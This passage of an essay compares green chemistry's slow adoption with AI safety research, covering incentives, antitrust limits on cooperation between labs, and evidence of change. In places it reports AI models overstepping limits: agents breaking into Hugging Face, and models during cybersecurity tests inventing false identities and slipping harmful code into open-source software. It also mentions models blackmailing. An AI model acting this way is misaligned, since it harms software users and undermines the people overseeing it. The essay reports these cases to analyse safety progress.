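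The grants are small but popular. According to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *2025 Year in Review*, academics submitted 266 proposals that year. The group funded eight of them (3 percent), four at $80,000 and four at $40,000. The total was $480,000, or less than $10,000 per member. Many more researchers were ready to work on the companies' problems than the companies were willing to fund.

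Drug companies can share these things because they make their money from patented molecules, and patients do not choose a medicine by the solvent used to make it. Tickner and Cattermole similarly concluded from their interviews that companies cooperate best on a common problem that none can solve alone, and that they should avoid collaborating on chemicals that set one company's product apart from another's.

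Briddell and Martínez, who work for the institute, write that members regard the group as a leading influence on their strategies for making drug ingredients sustainably. Companies that already cared about green chemistry were the most likely to join, so some would have changed without the group. The tools and comparisons still made the change cheaper for them.

### What AI companies chose to study

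The research AI companies publish gives some indication of which safety work they want to do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the papers by subject and considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table gives the number of papers on each subject and summarises their view of whether that work would make products more useful.

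| Subject | Papers | Effect on the product's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Large improvement |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could limit what a model can do |
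| Honesty | 3 | Large improvement |
| Safety by design | 2 | None likely soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, except that a less risky model has more uses |
| Building flawed models to study them | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 0 | Little, except that it may make such models usable |

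Delaney and colleagues use "safety by design" only for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Their examples include systems with mathematical guarantees and computer models of the human brain. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, also reduces a hazard within the system itself. Even counting the two papers on unlearning, only 5 percent of the total were about removing hazards in this broader sense.

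Usefulness explains the top of the table well, but not why only three papers were about honesty, which customers would value highly. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, so its founders' interests may have mattered more than commercial incentives in that area. Companies also keep some research secret, particularly when it could help a competitor or an attacker. The match between incentives and paper counts is only weak evidence, because the researchers judged the incentives themselves and already knew the counts.

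These figures are more than two years old, and the newer count of conference papers covers the whole field, not just these companies. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest in control if outside researchers showed it was promising. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives companies a stronger reason to be interested. Delaney and colleagues also expected alternatives to deep learning to remain neglected, because they take years to develop and none is a well-tested rival to the current method.

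Research cited by Bengio and colleagues has found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data can keep a model from learning it. This casts doubt on the earlier view of Delaney and colleagues, who thought filtering would probably work less well than unlearning, partly because a model might infer the missing facts.

### How human feedback spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People choose the better of two outputs from the system. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

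In 2022 OpenAI applied this to language models. Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. The new model was trained to follow the user's instructions rather than just continue a piece of text. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year, and its competitors adopted it too, without a regulator having to require it.

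Safety improved less than helpfulness, which was mainly what customers were paying for. The new models gave truthful answers more often and produced somewhat less toxic text, but they were no less biased. They also did worse on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed ordinary training text back in.

Delaney and colleagues point out that the same incentive is weaker for more ambitious versions of the technique. People can't reliably judge an answer they don't understand, which will matter more as models become more capable. One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. This might help supervise future models, but it does little for a product on sale today. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring benefits sooner. Human feedback also rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. A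 company that relies on customers to demand safety will therefore tend to fix faults that customers notice.

### Who pays the safety cost?

The safety cost of a design is what it gives up in performance, money or time compared with the ordinary one. For human feedback, the gain in usefulness outweighed this cost. Other techniques have a cost that customers won't cover, and a company has a commercial reason to adopt one only if:

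Extra sales + penalties avoided > safety cost

Suppose filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data would cost a company $30 million in extra work and lost customers, and would bring in $10 million from customers who wanted a safer model. If there were no penalty for not filtering, the company would lose $20 million by doing it. Filtering might also prevent $200 million of expected harm to other people, but this would not appear in the company's accounts. A regulator or large buyer could change the decision by offering something worth a little over $20 million, such as an earlier release. The reward only has to cover the company's loss, which may be much smaller than the harm prevented.

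This makes it important to measure the drawbacks of each safety technique. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on the reasons for good behaviour has few drawbacks. Unlearning can also appear to have few. In an experiment described by Delaney and colleagues, it lowered a model's scores on questions about dangerous biology and computer security almost to the level of guessing, with little loss on general tests. But general tests may miss the main drawback, which is that the model becomes less useful to biologists and security engineers who need that knowledge for legitimate work.

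Restricting how far a model pursues goals or gathers resources would probably cost developers much more in lost sales. A company that buys an agent to manage its supply chain wants it to plan ahead and keep going when something goes wrong. A developer selling Bengio's system without goals would lose even more of this business.

AI companies have one advantage over chemical companies because they train new models frequently and can introduce a cheap improvement in the next one without scrapping a factory. This advantage mostly disappears if the safer design replaces deep learning altogether. The companies' software, data and staff are suited to the current method, and researchers who built their careers on it would have to learn another, much like the chemists whose skills green chemistry threatened.

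Large customers could push AI companies toward safer designs, as Lowe's did with makers of paint strippers. A government or bank could refuse to buy any model that lacks certain protections. This should work best for hazards that affect the buyer, such as an agent that leaks or deletes files. It will work less well for knowledge of biological weapons, because a bank is no worse off if its customer-service model could also help a terrorist.

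### Can AI laboratories cooperate?

Part of the cost of safety comes from competition, because a laboratory that delays a release may lose customers. If all the leading laboratories spent three extra months on safety, none would fall behind the others.

AI companies already have a group that resembles the drug companies' roundtable. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share good safety practices and support research, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Like solvent guides, methods for testing a model are fairly easy to share, because customers rarely choose a product for its developer's tests. A more effective training method is harder to share because it may also improve the product.

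US antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. Drug companies call their joint research "pre-competitive", but Vertinsky notes that neither the courts nor the federal antitrust agencies have ever recognised such work as immune from challenge. The agencies used to offer a safe harbour for exchanges of data, which meant they would not normally object if the exchange met certain conditions. According to Milbank's *Competitor Benchmarking and Information Exchanges*, a neutral third party had to manage the exchange, the information had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five competitors.

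Drug companies can readily meet these conditions. The American Chemical Society can act as the neutral party, there are dozens of members, and a comparison of solvent use is still helpful after three months. AI laboratories would struggle to meet them. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a member could often guess whose figures were whose. A warning about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards would also be almost useless after three months.

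The agencies have withdrawn that safe harbour, along with their broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on new guidance, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

The legal risk became more concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. To win, the subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, because a company may normally decide on its own to slow down, and its leaders may say so.

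Good intentions might not be enough to defend an agreement between companies to delay AI models. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this as a justification for preventing competition. An agreement to delay AI models would differ in many ways, but its supporters would face a similar difficulty, because they too would be arguing that competition is dangerous.

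The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Laboratories can probably share a test for dangerous capabilities without much legal risk. An agreement to hold back products carries far more risk, and a shared limit on perplexity could count as one.

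The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* page describes a panel that considered whether AI competitors can cooperate on safety under existing law or need clearer guidance from the agencies. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Some experts the Chamber consulted about collaboration more generally want the agencies to restore safe harbours. One wrote that lawyers had relied on the old safe-harbour conditions for nearly three decades, and that the conditions began in health care but were used in many other industries.

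Guidance would be enough for most of what the Frontier Model Forum does. The agencies could update the old conditions to let a neutral body relay urgent safety warnings immediately, even among three or four companies, as long as the warnings left out prices, customers and release dates. Each company would decide for itself how to respond. A common limit on capability would carry less legal risk if a government imposed it, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their competitors.

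## Judging whether chemistry has changed

To judge whether green chemistry has worked, people have counted award winners, patents, sales, pounds of waste and individual projects inside factories. Their answers differ a great deal, partly because some of these counts are much better evidence than others, and partly because the counts measure different kinds of change.

### What award winners said about themselves

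Winners of the Green Chemistry Challenge Awards are credited with eliminating 830 million pounds of hazardous chemicals a year, which is the most quoted figure and the weakest. EPA's *Information About the Green Chemistry Challenge* gives this total for the 133 winners through 2022, based on their own nominations.

The total has barely changed since 2015, when it was 826 million pounds, according to Fitzpatrick in *This Week in EPA Science*. EPA gave the same figure for the 118 winners through 2019. The next 15 winners therefore added only about 4 million pounds, or roughly 270,000 each, while the first 118 averaged 7 million. A few early winners in high-volume industries may account for most of the total, or EPA may not have updated it consistently. The yearly total is also accurate only if every winning process still runs at the scale its developer described, and some of them date from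 the 1990s.

The total could also be too low, because it leaves out every entry that didn't win, and EPA received more than 1,800 nominations in the programme's first 25 years. The awards are good evidence that chemists can invent safer processes and that some of these are used on a large scale. But they can't measure how much of the industry has changed, because nobody nominates unchanged processes.

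### Patents and market share

Patents cover far more inventions than awards do, and companies apply for them whether or not they want to look green. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to use patents to track green chemistry. Its *Sustainable Chemistry* reports that this was not possible for the whole field because of how the international patent system classifies inventions. A cleaner process for making a drug can be in the same class as the more polluting one it replaces. The OECD instead counted a few technologies it could identify reliably, and warned that they did not represent the whole field.

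Patents also record inventions that nobody uses and miss those that companies keep as trade secrets, but they still have some value as evidence. *Patents and P2* (Brouhle, Graham and Ramirez Harrington, 2022) followed a sample of manufacturing companies for 12 years and estimated that each environmental patent initially cut a company's toxic releases by 5.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for each ordinary pollution prevention practice, which usually adapts a known method. The effect of patents also lasted longer, apparently because one invention made later ones easier. But companies have also patented chimney scrubbers in response to air pollution rules, so a growing number of environmental patents need not mean that designers are removing hazards.

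Sales figures should show whether anyone buys the results of green chemistry. The two best-known estimates of its share are about 1 percent of the chemical sector, which Matus and colleagues quoted in 2012, and 14.3 percent of the market in 2019. The second comes from *Green Chemistry: A Strong Driver of Innovation, Growth, and Business Opportunity* (Golden, Handfield and colleagues, 2021), a report that the Green Chemistry & Commerce Council commissioned.

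The market share of green chemistry did not grow fourteenfold in the years between. Golden and colleagues used scanned sales from American shops to count products marketed as green chemistry, in ten categories of packaged goods that included products with green chemistry formulations. Their definition covers chemicals that are safer, reduce waste and greenhouse gas emissions "and/or" use renewable ingredients, so a product could qualify just because its ingredients came from plants. Most of the chemical industry's output goes to other factories and never carries a label for shoppers.

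The figures do support the narrower claim that shoppers buy more green-labeled goods than they used to. In those ten categories, the share of green-marketed products rose from 10.1 percent in 2015 to 14.3 percent in 2019. Their sales grew 11.3 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent for conventional products. The figures don't measure how many of these goods are less hazardous, and the "BPA-free" bottles showed that a label doesn't guarantee it.

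A change in definition can alter these estimates more than a change in chemistry. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2019, Anne Kolton of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, said its members were investing more than $12 billion a year in research to help advance "sustainable chemistry". Her examples included a refrigerant that lowers greenhouse gas emissions and a plastic film that protects crops. She warned against defining the term by a single attribute, such as a chemical's hazards. Under her definition, a hazardous chemical could count if it served a good purpose and companies managed the risk, so the industry was already doing a great deal of sustainable chemistry.

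Timothy Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified at the same hearing. In *Chemical Innovation*, Persons (2019) reported that people in the field define and assess sustainability differently and that this holds back adoption. When his office made them choose between goals, reducing toxicity came first. An estimate of market share based on toxicity would be the most useful for judging safety by design, but also the hardest to produce, because so many chemicals lack good safety data.

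### Falling waste in the drug industry

Waste records measure more directly what happens in factories. Drug companies had reported that green chemistry was greatly reducing their toxic waste, and researchers checked this against the Toxics Release Inventory, the register Congress created after Bhopal. Their study, *Can pollutant release and transfer registers (PRTRs) be used to assess implementation*, found that the quantity of toxic chemicals that drug factories released or otherwise managed as waste fell by more than 60 percent between 2002 and 2011, or almost 10 percent a year.

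This figure covers waste that factories recycled or treated as well as what they released, so a company could not lower it by fitting a better filter, though it could by outsourcing. The researchers considered outsourcing and changes in output, regulation, waste handling and reporting, and concluded that none appeared to be driving the decline. They also found the decline across the whole sector. They called green chemistry "a major contributing factor", citing the many improved processes that drug companies had published.

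The researchers ruled out the other explanations they could think of and gave green chemistry much of the credit for the decline that remained unexplained. This is plausible, because published examples such as Pfizer's process for sertraline did remove large amounts of waste. But the study had no comparison group of similar factories that ignored green chemistry. The decline was also under way before the drug companies' roundtable began in 2005, so the roundtable cannot have started it.

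Process mass intensity, the kilograms of material used per kilogram of product, would be a good check on whether the improvement continued after 2011. It counts every solvent, including those the register does not list. But members of the roundtable compare their figures privately, and the average could rise simply because new drugs take more steps to make.

Drug companies use unusually large amounts of solvent and can share their methods more freely than most companies, so a 60 percent fall there is weak evidence of a similar fall among makers of paint, plastics or metal parts.

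### Comparing a project with what would have happened anyway

Toxic releases in the United States have fallen for many reasons, including regulation, recessions and the movement of factories abroad. To find out what source reduction contributed, researchers have to estimate what factories would have released without it. Ranson, Cox and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases from U.S. Manufacturing*. They used difference-in-differences, which measures the change in a group that took some action, then subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that did not.

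Suppose a paint factory releases 100 kilograms each of toluene and xylene, and carries out a project to reduce the toluene. The next year it releases 76 kilograms of toluene and 90 of xylene. The project did not involve xylene, so that fall of 10 percent presumably happened because the factory made less paint, and toluene would have fallen to about 90 kilograms anyway. The researchers worked with natural logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences:

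Effect = change in ln(toluene) − change in ln(xylene)

Effect = ln(76 ÷ 100) − ln(90 ÷ 100) = −0.274 + 0.105 = −0.169

This corresponds to a cut of about 16 percent. Someone who looked only at the toluene would have credited the project with 24 percent.

Ranson and colleagues applied this reasoning to nearly every source reduction project that American factories reported between 1991 and 2012. They dropped factories that never reported a project, and years in which the reporting rules for a chemical or industry differed. This left 334,000 projects at 21,550 factories, covering 557 chemicals. They treated each year as a separate experiment and compared projects only with factories still reporting that year, because a closed factory is a poor basis for estimating what an open one would have done.

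They made the comparison in two ways. The first compared the targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same factory, as in the paint example, which allows for changes in the factory's output. By this measure, the average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 16 percent in its first year. The second compared the same chemical at different factories in the same industry, which allows for new regulations or technology affecting that chemical, and by this measure the cut was 9 percent. In both cases, the two groups had followed similar trends before the project, then separated sharply in the year it began. The effect lasted at least five years.

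Ranson and colleagues suggest that substitution may explain why the first estimate is higher. If the paint factory replaced toluene with xylene, toluene would fall and xylene would rise, so comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit. Comparing the factory's toluene with other factories' toluene would avoid this but would miss the extra xylene. Neither comparison would detect a switch to an unlisted chemical, so the study can't rule out regrettable substitution.

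A manager who redesigns a process might also install a treatment system that year, and the project would then get credit for the effects of both. The researchers checked for this by repeating the analysis with all the waste each factory generated, before any treatment, and found similar effects. They could not test for everything else that might change in the same year, such as a switch to a different mix of products. But some projects worked so well that the factory fell below the reporting threshold and dropped out of the data, which would make the estimates too low.

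EPA paid for the study, and one of the researchers worked on the agency's register, so EPA had some interest in a good result. But the data are public, and other researchers can repeat the work. The study is the strongest evidence available on whether redesign reduces pollution in ordinary factories, and it shows which kinds of project reduce pollution the most.

| Kind of project | First-year change in releases, 1991–2012 | EPA's update, 1991–2021 |
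|---|---|---|
| Changing raw materials | −20 percent | −20 percent |
| Changing how parts are cleaned and degreased | −15 percent | No separate category |
| Changing the product | −13 percent | −12 percent |
| Changing the process or equipment | Figure not given in the text | −8 percent |
| Better operating practices | About −5 percent | −5 percent |
| Better control of inventory | None detected | −4 percent |

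The projects at the top generally require a redesign, while those at the bottom involve better schedules, labels and record-keeping. Ranson and colleagues sum this up as "you get what you pay for". The pattern supports the main idea of green chemistry.

The update in the last column comes from EPA's *Measuring the Impact of Source Reduction*, which groups the projects into five categories instead of the original eight. It repeats the range of 9 to 16 percent for the average project and estimates that source reduction prevented between 6 and 19 billion pounds of releases from 1991 to 2021. In August 2025, EPA published a shorter summary under the same title, with data through 2023 on 480,000 activities at more than 24,000 facilities. It gives single figures of 16 percent for the average project and 23 billion pounds for the total.

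The original study estimated that source reduction prevented between 9 and 24 percent of what factories would otherwise have released from 1991 to 2012, depending on the comparison used. Even the low estimate is billions of pounds of releases, but the high one is well over twice as much. The new figures seem to rest on the more favourable comparison. The shorter summary mentions "important limitations" but gives no range, so its readers would not learn that another reasonable method gives 9 percent and a much smaller total.

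### Why another study found that the effect fades

An earlier study of the same register, Harrington, Deltas and Khanna's *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* (2014), was less encouraging. It found that new prevention techniques substantially reduced releases between 1991 and 2001, but that the effect disappeared within four to five years. Factories that kept adopting new techniques ended up with releases 35 to 50 percent lower.

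Part of the difference may come from the method. Harrington and colleagues used a dynamic panel model, in which this year's releases depend partly on last year's. In a simple model of this kind, the effect of a single project shrinks by the same proportion every year:

Effect after *t* years = first-year effect × *r* to the power of *t*

Suppose the first-year effect is 20 percent and *r*, the share that carries over each year, is one half. The effect then falls to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and just over 1 percent after four. A factory that carries out a similar project every year builds up a lasting reduction:

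Lasting reduction = first-year effect ÷ (1 − *r*) = 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 percent

With these invented numbers, one model produces both of the study's findings. A model like this may not accurately describe a project that permanently cuts releases. Ranson and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the effect separately for each year, without assuming any particular pattern.

Brouhle and colleagues found that companies that had recently adopted prevention practices were more likely to adopt others. If factories often followed one project with another on the same chemical, later projects may account for some of the lasting effect that Ranson and colleagues measured. Both results could then come from the same factories, where releases stay down because engineers keep working to reduce them.

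The two studies also seem to have measured different totals. Ranson and colleagues looked only at the chemical a project targeted, while the earlier team studied the releases of whole facilities. If the targeted chemical makes up a tenth of a factory's releases, cutting it by 16 percent lowers the total by only 1.6 percent, a drop that other changes could easily hide. Khanna, Deltas and Joshi raised this possibility in *Pollution Prevention*, a preliminary report, after failing to find a strong link between prevention and total releases. They had even found that releases were higher in years when a factory adopted more prevention practices, perhaps because some unmeasured factor was raising both.

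Replacing a solvent or raw material should reduce its release for as long as the new process runs, so that effect is unlikely to disappear within five years. Better housekeeping is easier to abandon when the manager who introduced it leaves. The effect could therefore fade in some factories and last in others. A study that followed each type of project separately for ten years could test this.

### How much source reduction is green chemistry?

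Most of these projects did not involve new chemistry. Gibbs and Gaona (2023), in *Source Reduction*, counted the projects that factories reported between 2012 and 2021. About 8 percent were green chemistry (2,393 of the roughly 28,500 in the categories they list). Operating practices and training was the largest category, with 8,658 projects, and inventory and material management had 4,154. These two kinds of project are the least effective, and together they made up about 45 percent of the total.

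EPA's *Green Chemistry and Engineering Activities* gives a higher number, 4,907 between 2019 and 2023, or nearly 1,000 a year. This count includes green engineering, and factories classify their own activities. According to EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024), factories reported 3,589 prevention activities of all kinds in 2022. If EPA counted both figures in the same way, green chemistry and engineering would account for about a quarter of all prevention activities.

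Some of the activities in the higher count are fairly modest. A manufacturer of metal parts bought raw materials containing less lead because its customers wanted them, and a maker of pumps and motors switched to a paint with much less xylene. Both changes reduce a hazard at its source, so they belong in the count. But the manufacturers chose existing products, and chemists at the paint company may have done the harder work.

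Factories may also be starting fewer projects than they used to. They reported about 370,000 from 1991 to 2012, or nearly 17,000 a year. EPA's later total of 480,000 implies only about 10,000 a year since then, if the agency still counts them the same way. Khanna and colleagues found diminishing returns in their data, with companies making the easy improvements first. Regulators may also be giving the subject less attention than they once did.

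Gibbs and Gaona found that more than three-quarters of the facilities on the register had reported no source reduction in the previous five years. About 23 percent of manufacturing sites had reported some in 1999 alone, so the practice does not seem to have spread. The comparison is rough because the newer figure also covers mines and power plants, which carry out fewer projects. The figures for individual chemicals are just as low. Only 11 percent of reports on dichloromethane mentioned any source reduction, and 282 facilities that handled it had carried out no project in five years.

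The overall decline in toxic releases is therefore weaker evidence of redesign than it might seem. Releases from all facilities were 21 percent lower in 2022 than in 2013, but those from manufacturing, where most source reduction happens, fell by only 9 percent. The value manufacturing added to the economy grew by 14 percent over those years, so factories did release somewhat less relative to what they produced.

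### Can the optimists and the critics both be right?

Julie Zimmerman, deputy director of Yale's centre for green chemistry, told the House committee in 2019 that the field was an experiment that had worked "perhaps beyond anyone's most ambitious predictions". She explained in written testimony that the research was excellent, with more than 300 review articles each cited at least 100 times. She also said that chemists had invented materials that were safer and performed better, and that companies in health care, farming, energy and electronics had profited from them.

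In January 2026, Lipshutz and Handa acknowledged significant progress but concluded that the transition green chemistry's founders imagined was still incomplete. They wrote that many university laboratories and many makers of drugs, farm chemicals and flavourings had not completely adopted the twelve principles, and that some had not adopted them even partly. In their view, most chemists still work in organic solvents and prefer the reagents they already know.

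These verdicts are more compatible than they sound. Zimmerman also told the committee that green chemistry was "still the exception to the rule", and that chemists were not practising it systematically or at scale. When a congressman asked the witnesses for examples of successful innovations, Zimmerman replied that there were many one-off examples and that the bigger issue was the lack of a system. Johnson (2019), who chaired the committee, drew the same conclusion from the hearing and later told the House that adoption had been slow.

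The two sides mainly judge different outcomes. Zimmerman's evidence of success concerns research and individual products, and by those standards the claim is reasonable. A field that hardly existed in 1990 now has its own journals, a large literature and well over a hundred award-winning technologies, some of which have replaced hazardous processes in large factories. Citations are a weak measure of usefulness, as the thousand papers on ionic liquids suggest, but the products are stronger evidence. Lipshutz and Handa ask whether ordinary chemists now avoid hazards by default. The factory data support their side, since most facilities report no source reduction and most reduction projects that do take place are not green chemistry.

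Both sides also had something to gain from describing a shortfall. Zimmerman was supporting a bill to coordinate research on sustainable chemistry, and it helped her case to argue that the field had proved itself but needed more support. Lipshutz and Handa were proposing to replace the twelve principles, and a replacement would be unnecessary if the principles had worked. Neither side gave a figure for how many chemists had changed their habits. Zimmerman came closest when she told the committee that less than 10 percent of chemistry departments were at universities offering programmes in green chemistry.

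## Judging whether AI development has changed

Optimists and critics of green chemistry differ over three outcomes that also apply to AI: more safety research, safer products, and a change in what developers build by default. Research is the easiest to count because papers are public. Products are harder to judge because a model can cause less harm in use while becoming more dangerous in ways that don't show in use. Changes in defaults are the hardest to judge because a few companies set them in private.

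### More safety papers

The 2026 count of 55,794 conference papers, which ends before NeurIPS 2026, gives the broadest view of research. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. "AI safety" here mainly means the risks of frontier models and of systems that pursue the wrong goals, so it excludes most work on bias or factual errors.

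By this count, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, to 999, while the total number of accepted papers, judging by these percentages, grew from about 3,000 to about 12,000. The conferences therefore added about eight papers on other subjects for each additional safety paper.

Errors by the language model are unlikely to explain the rise. It labelled only 0.3 percent of the 2019 papers as safety, so it can't have wrongly given that label to more than 0.3 percent. Errors may be more common now that many more abstracts mention safety, but they could explain most of the rise only if the model wrongly labelled about 4 percent of all papers as safety. Its reasoning for each paper is public, so outsiders can check the labels.

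The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily judge) | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
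| Monitoring | 53 |
| Nine other topics together | 159 |

None of the 17 topics corresponds to safety by design. A paper on filtering training data might be filed under alignment training, safeguards or biological risk, which has only three papers. The count therefore can't show how much of the growth came from work on removing hazards. Interpretability, the largest topic since 2023, helps people understand a model but doesn't by itself make it safer.

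The count leaves out work published elsewhere and does not measure whether a paper reduces any serious risk. The language model received only titles and abstracts, so it relied on how authors described their own work and could have counted some safetywashing as safety research.

### What the companies publish

Only some of the leading companies followed the wider trend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 86 Anthropic blog posts from 2021 to 2025, 59 OpenAI blog posts since 2016, and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and work rated above 50% counted as safety research. The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

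This is weak evidence that Anthropic does less safety work. The analysis counts a product announcement the same as a year of research, and a title reveals less than an abstract. Anthropic averaged about 17 posts a year, so reclassifying one post would change a year's share by about 6 percentage points. The share could also fall while safety work grew. If a company went from 8 safety posts out of 10 to 15 out of 30, its share would drop from 80 to 50 percent even though it had published nearly twice as much on safety. The analysis suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

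The share of staff or computing power devoted to safety would be a better measure, but AI companies rarely publish it in a form outsiders can compare.

### Are researchers choosing the easy problems?

More research will not help much if it avoids the problems that matter. Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers do avoid them, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

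Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when someone or something could tamper with the evidence people use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she moves into policy. Bob studies debate between AI systems and soon has some small results. Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something but not whether it will ever matter, so they keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will work on easy problems.

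Wentworth thinks many newcomers also back away as soon as they glimpse the central difficulty, then find reasons to work on something simpler. Companies are similarly tempted to adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community.

The thousand papers on ionic liquids suggest that researchers can gather around a topic because it produces publishable results. But Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones, and assumes that most researchers have chosen badly. Easier work has produced useful results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with a fairly simple change to the training examples, and Pfizer's chemists eliminated hundreds of tonnes of waste without solving toxicity prediction. Ease also doesn't explain every gap in the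 research, since control had only nine conference papers even though researchers can study it with existing models.

Some researchers say their work on simpler problems will make it safe to use AI systems to solve the harder ones. Wentworth treats this as a rationalisation. Their claim has become more plausible because AI systems now solve open mathematical problems, but nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned as reliably as a computer can check a mathematical proof.

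### Safer products or better safeguards?

To find out whether models themselves are becoming safer, an evaluator would have to test successive generations in the same way, with and without their added safeguards. Suppose the evaluator gives two models the same 100 dangerous tasks. These figures are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without safeguards | 40 | 60 |
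| Tasks completed with safeguards | 4 | 3 |
| Share of the dangerous ability blocked | 90 percent | 95 percent |

The newer product is safer while its safeguards work, but its hazard has grown by half. A criminal who stole the newer model's weights or bypassed its filters would have a more dangerous tool. A company that published only the middle row could truthfully report an improvement.

The real evidence is less tidy, but it suggests a similar pattern for misuse. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would have access to the most powerful of these abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limiting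 access reduced exposure but did not remove the abilities from the model.

Unwanted behaviour by the model itself is harder to track. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. In some of them, a model tried to invent false identities online or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of this activity and that two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

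These counts do not show that Anthropic's model is less safe, because they do not account for how long each model ran, how much freedom it had or how closely people watched it. A single count also cannot show a trend. If one model takes 10 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 hours and its successor takes 20 in 10,000 hours, the number has doubled but the rate has fallen by 80 percent.

The institute could produce a consistent series if it tested every leading model, but companies can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. In a December written answer about Anthropic (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the institute continued to test the most capable models before deployment, but did not mention the refusal.

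Anthropic's training methods are the best evidence that developers have improved how models behave, although Kutasov and colleagues tested them mostly on older models. Fortune (2026) reported a harsher judgement from Marks, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". His judgement is compatible with the large reductions Kutasov and colleagues measured.

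### Has the default changed?

At least one company has removed dangerous material from the training data of a major model. When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it wrote in their model card that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity content before pretraining, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Users of an open-weight model can bypass added safeguards, so OpenAI had particularly good reason to reduce the hazard at the source.

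This is a real case of safety by design, but it covers only one kind of knowledge. It doesn't show that developers routinely leave dangerous abilities out of their models, and Astra suggests that they don't in cybersecurity. The main changes companies announced in late 2026 were to pace, staffing and access.

On November 30, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing frontier capabilities to work such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new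 model to improve future ones.

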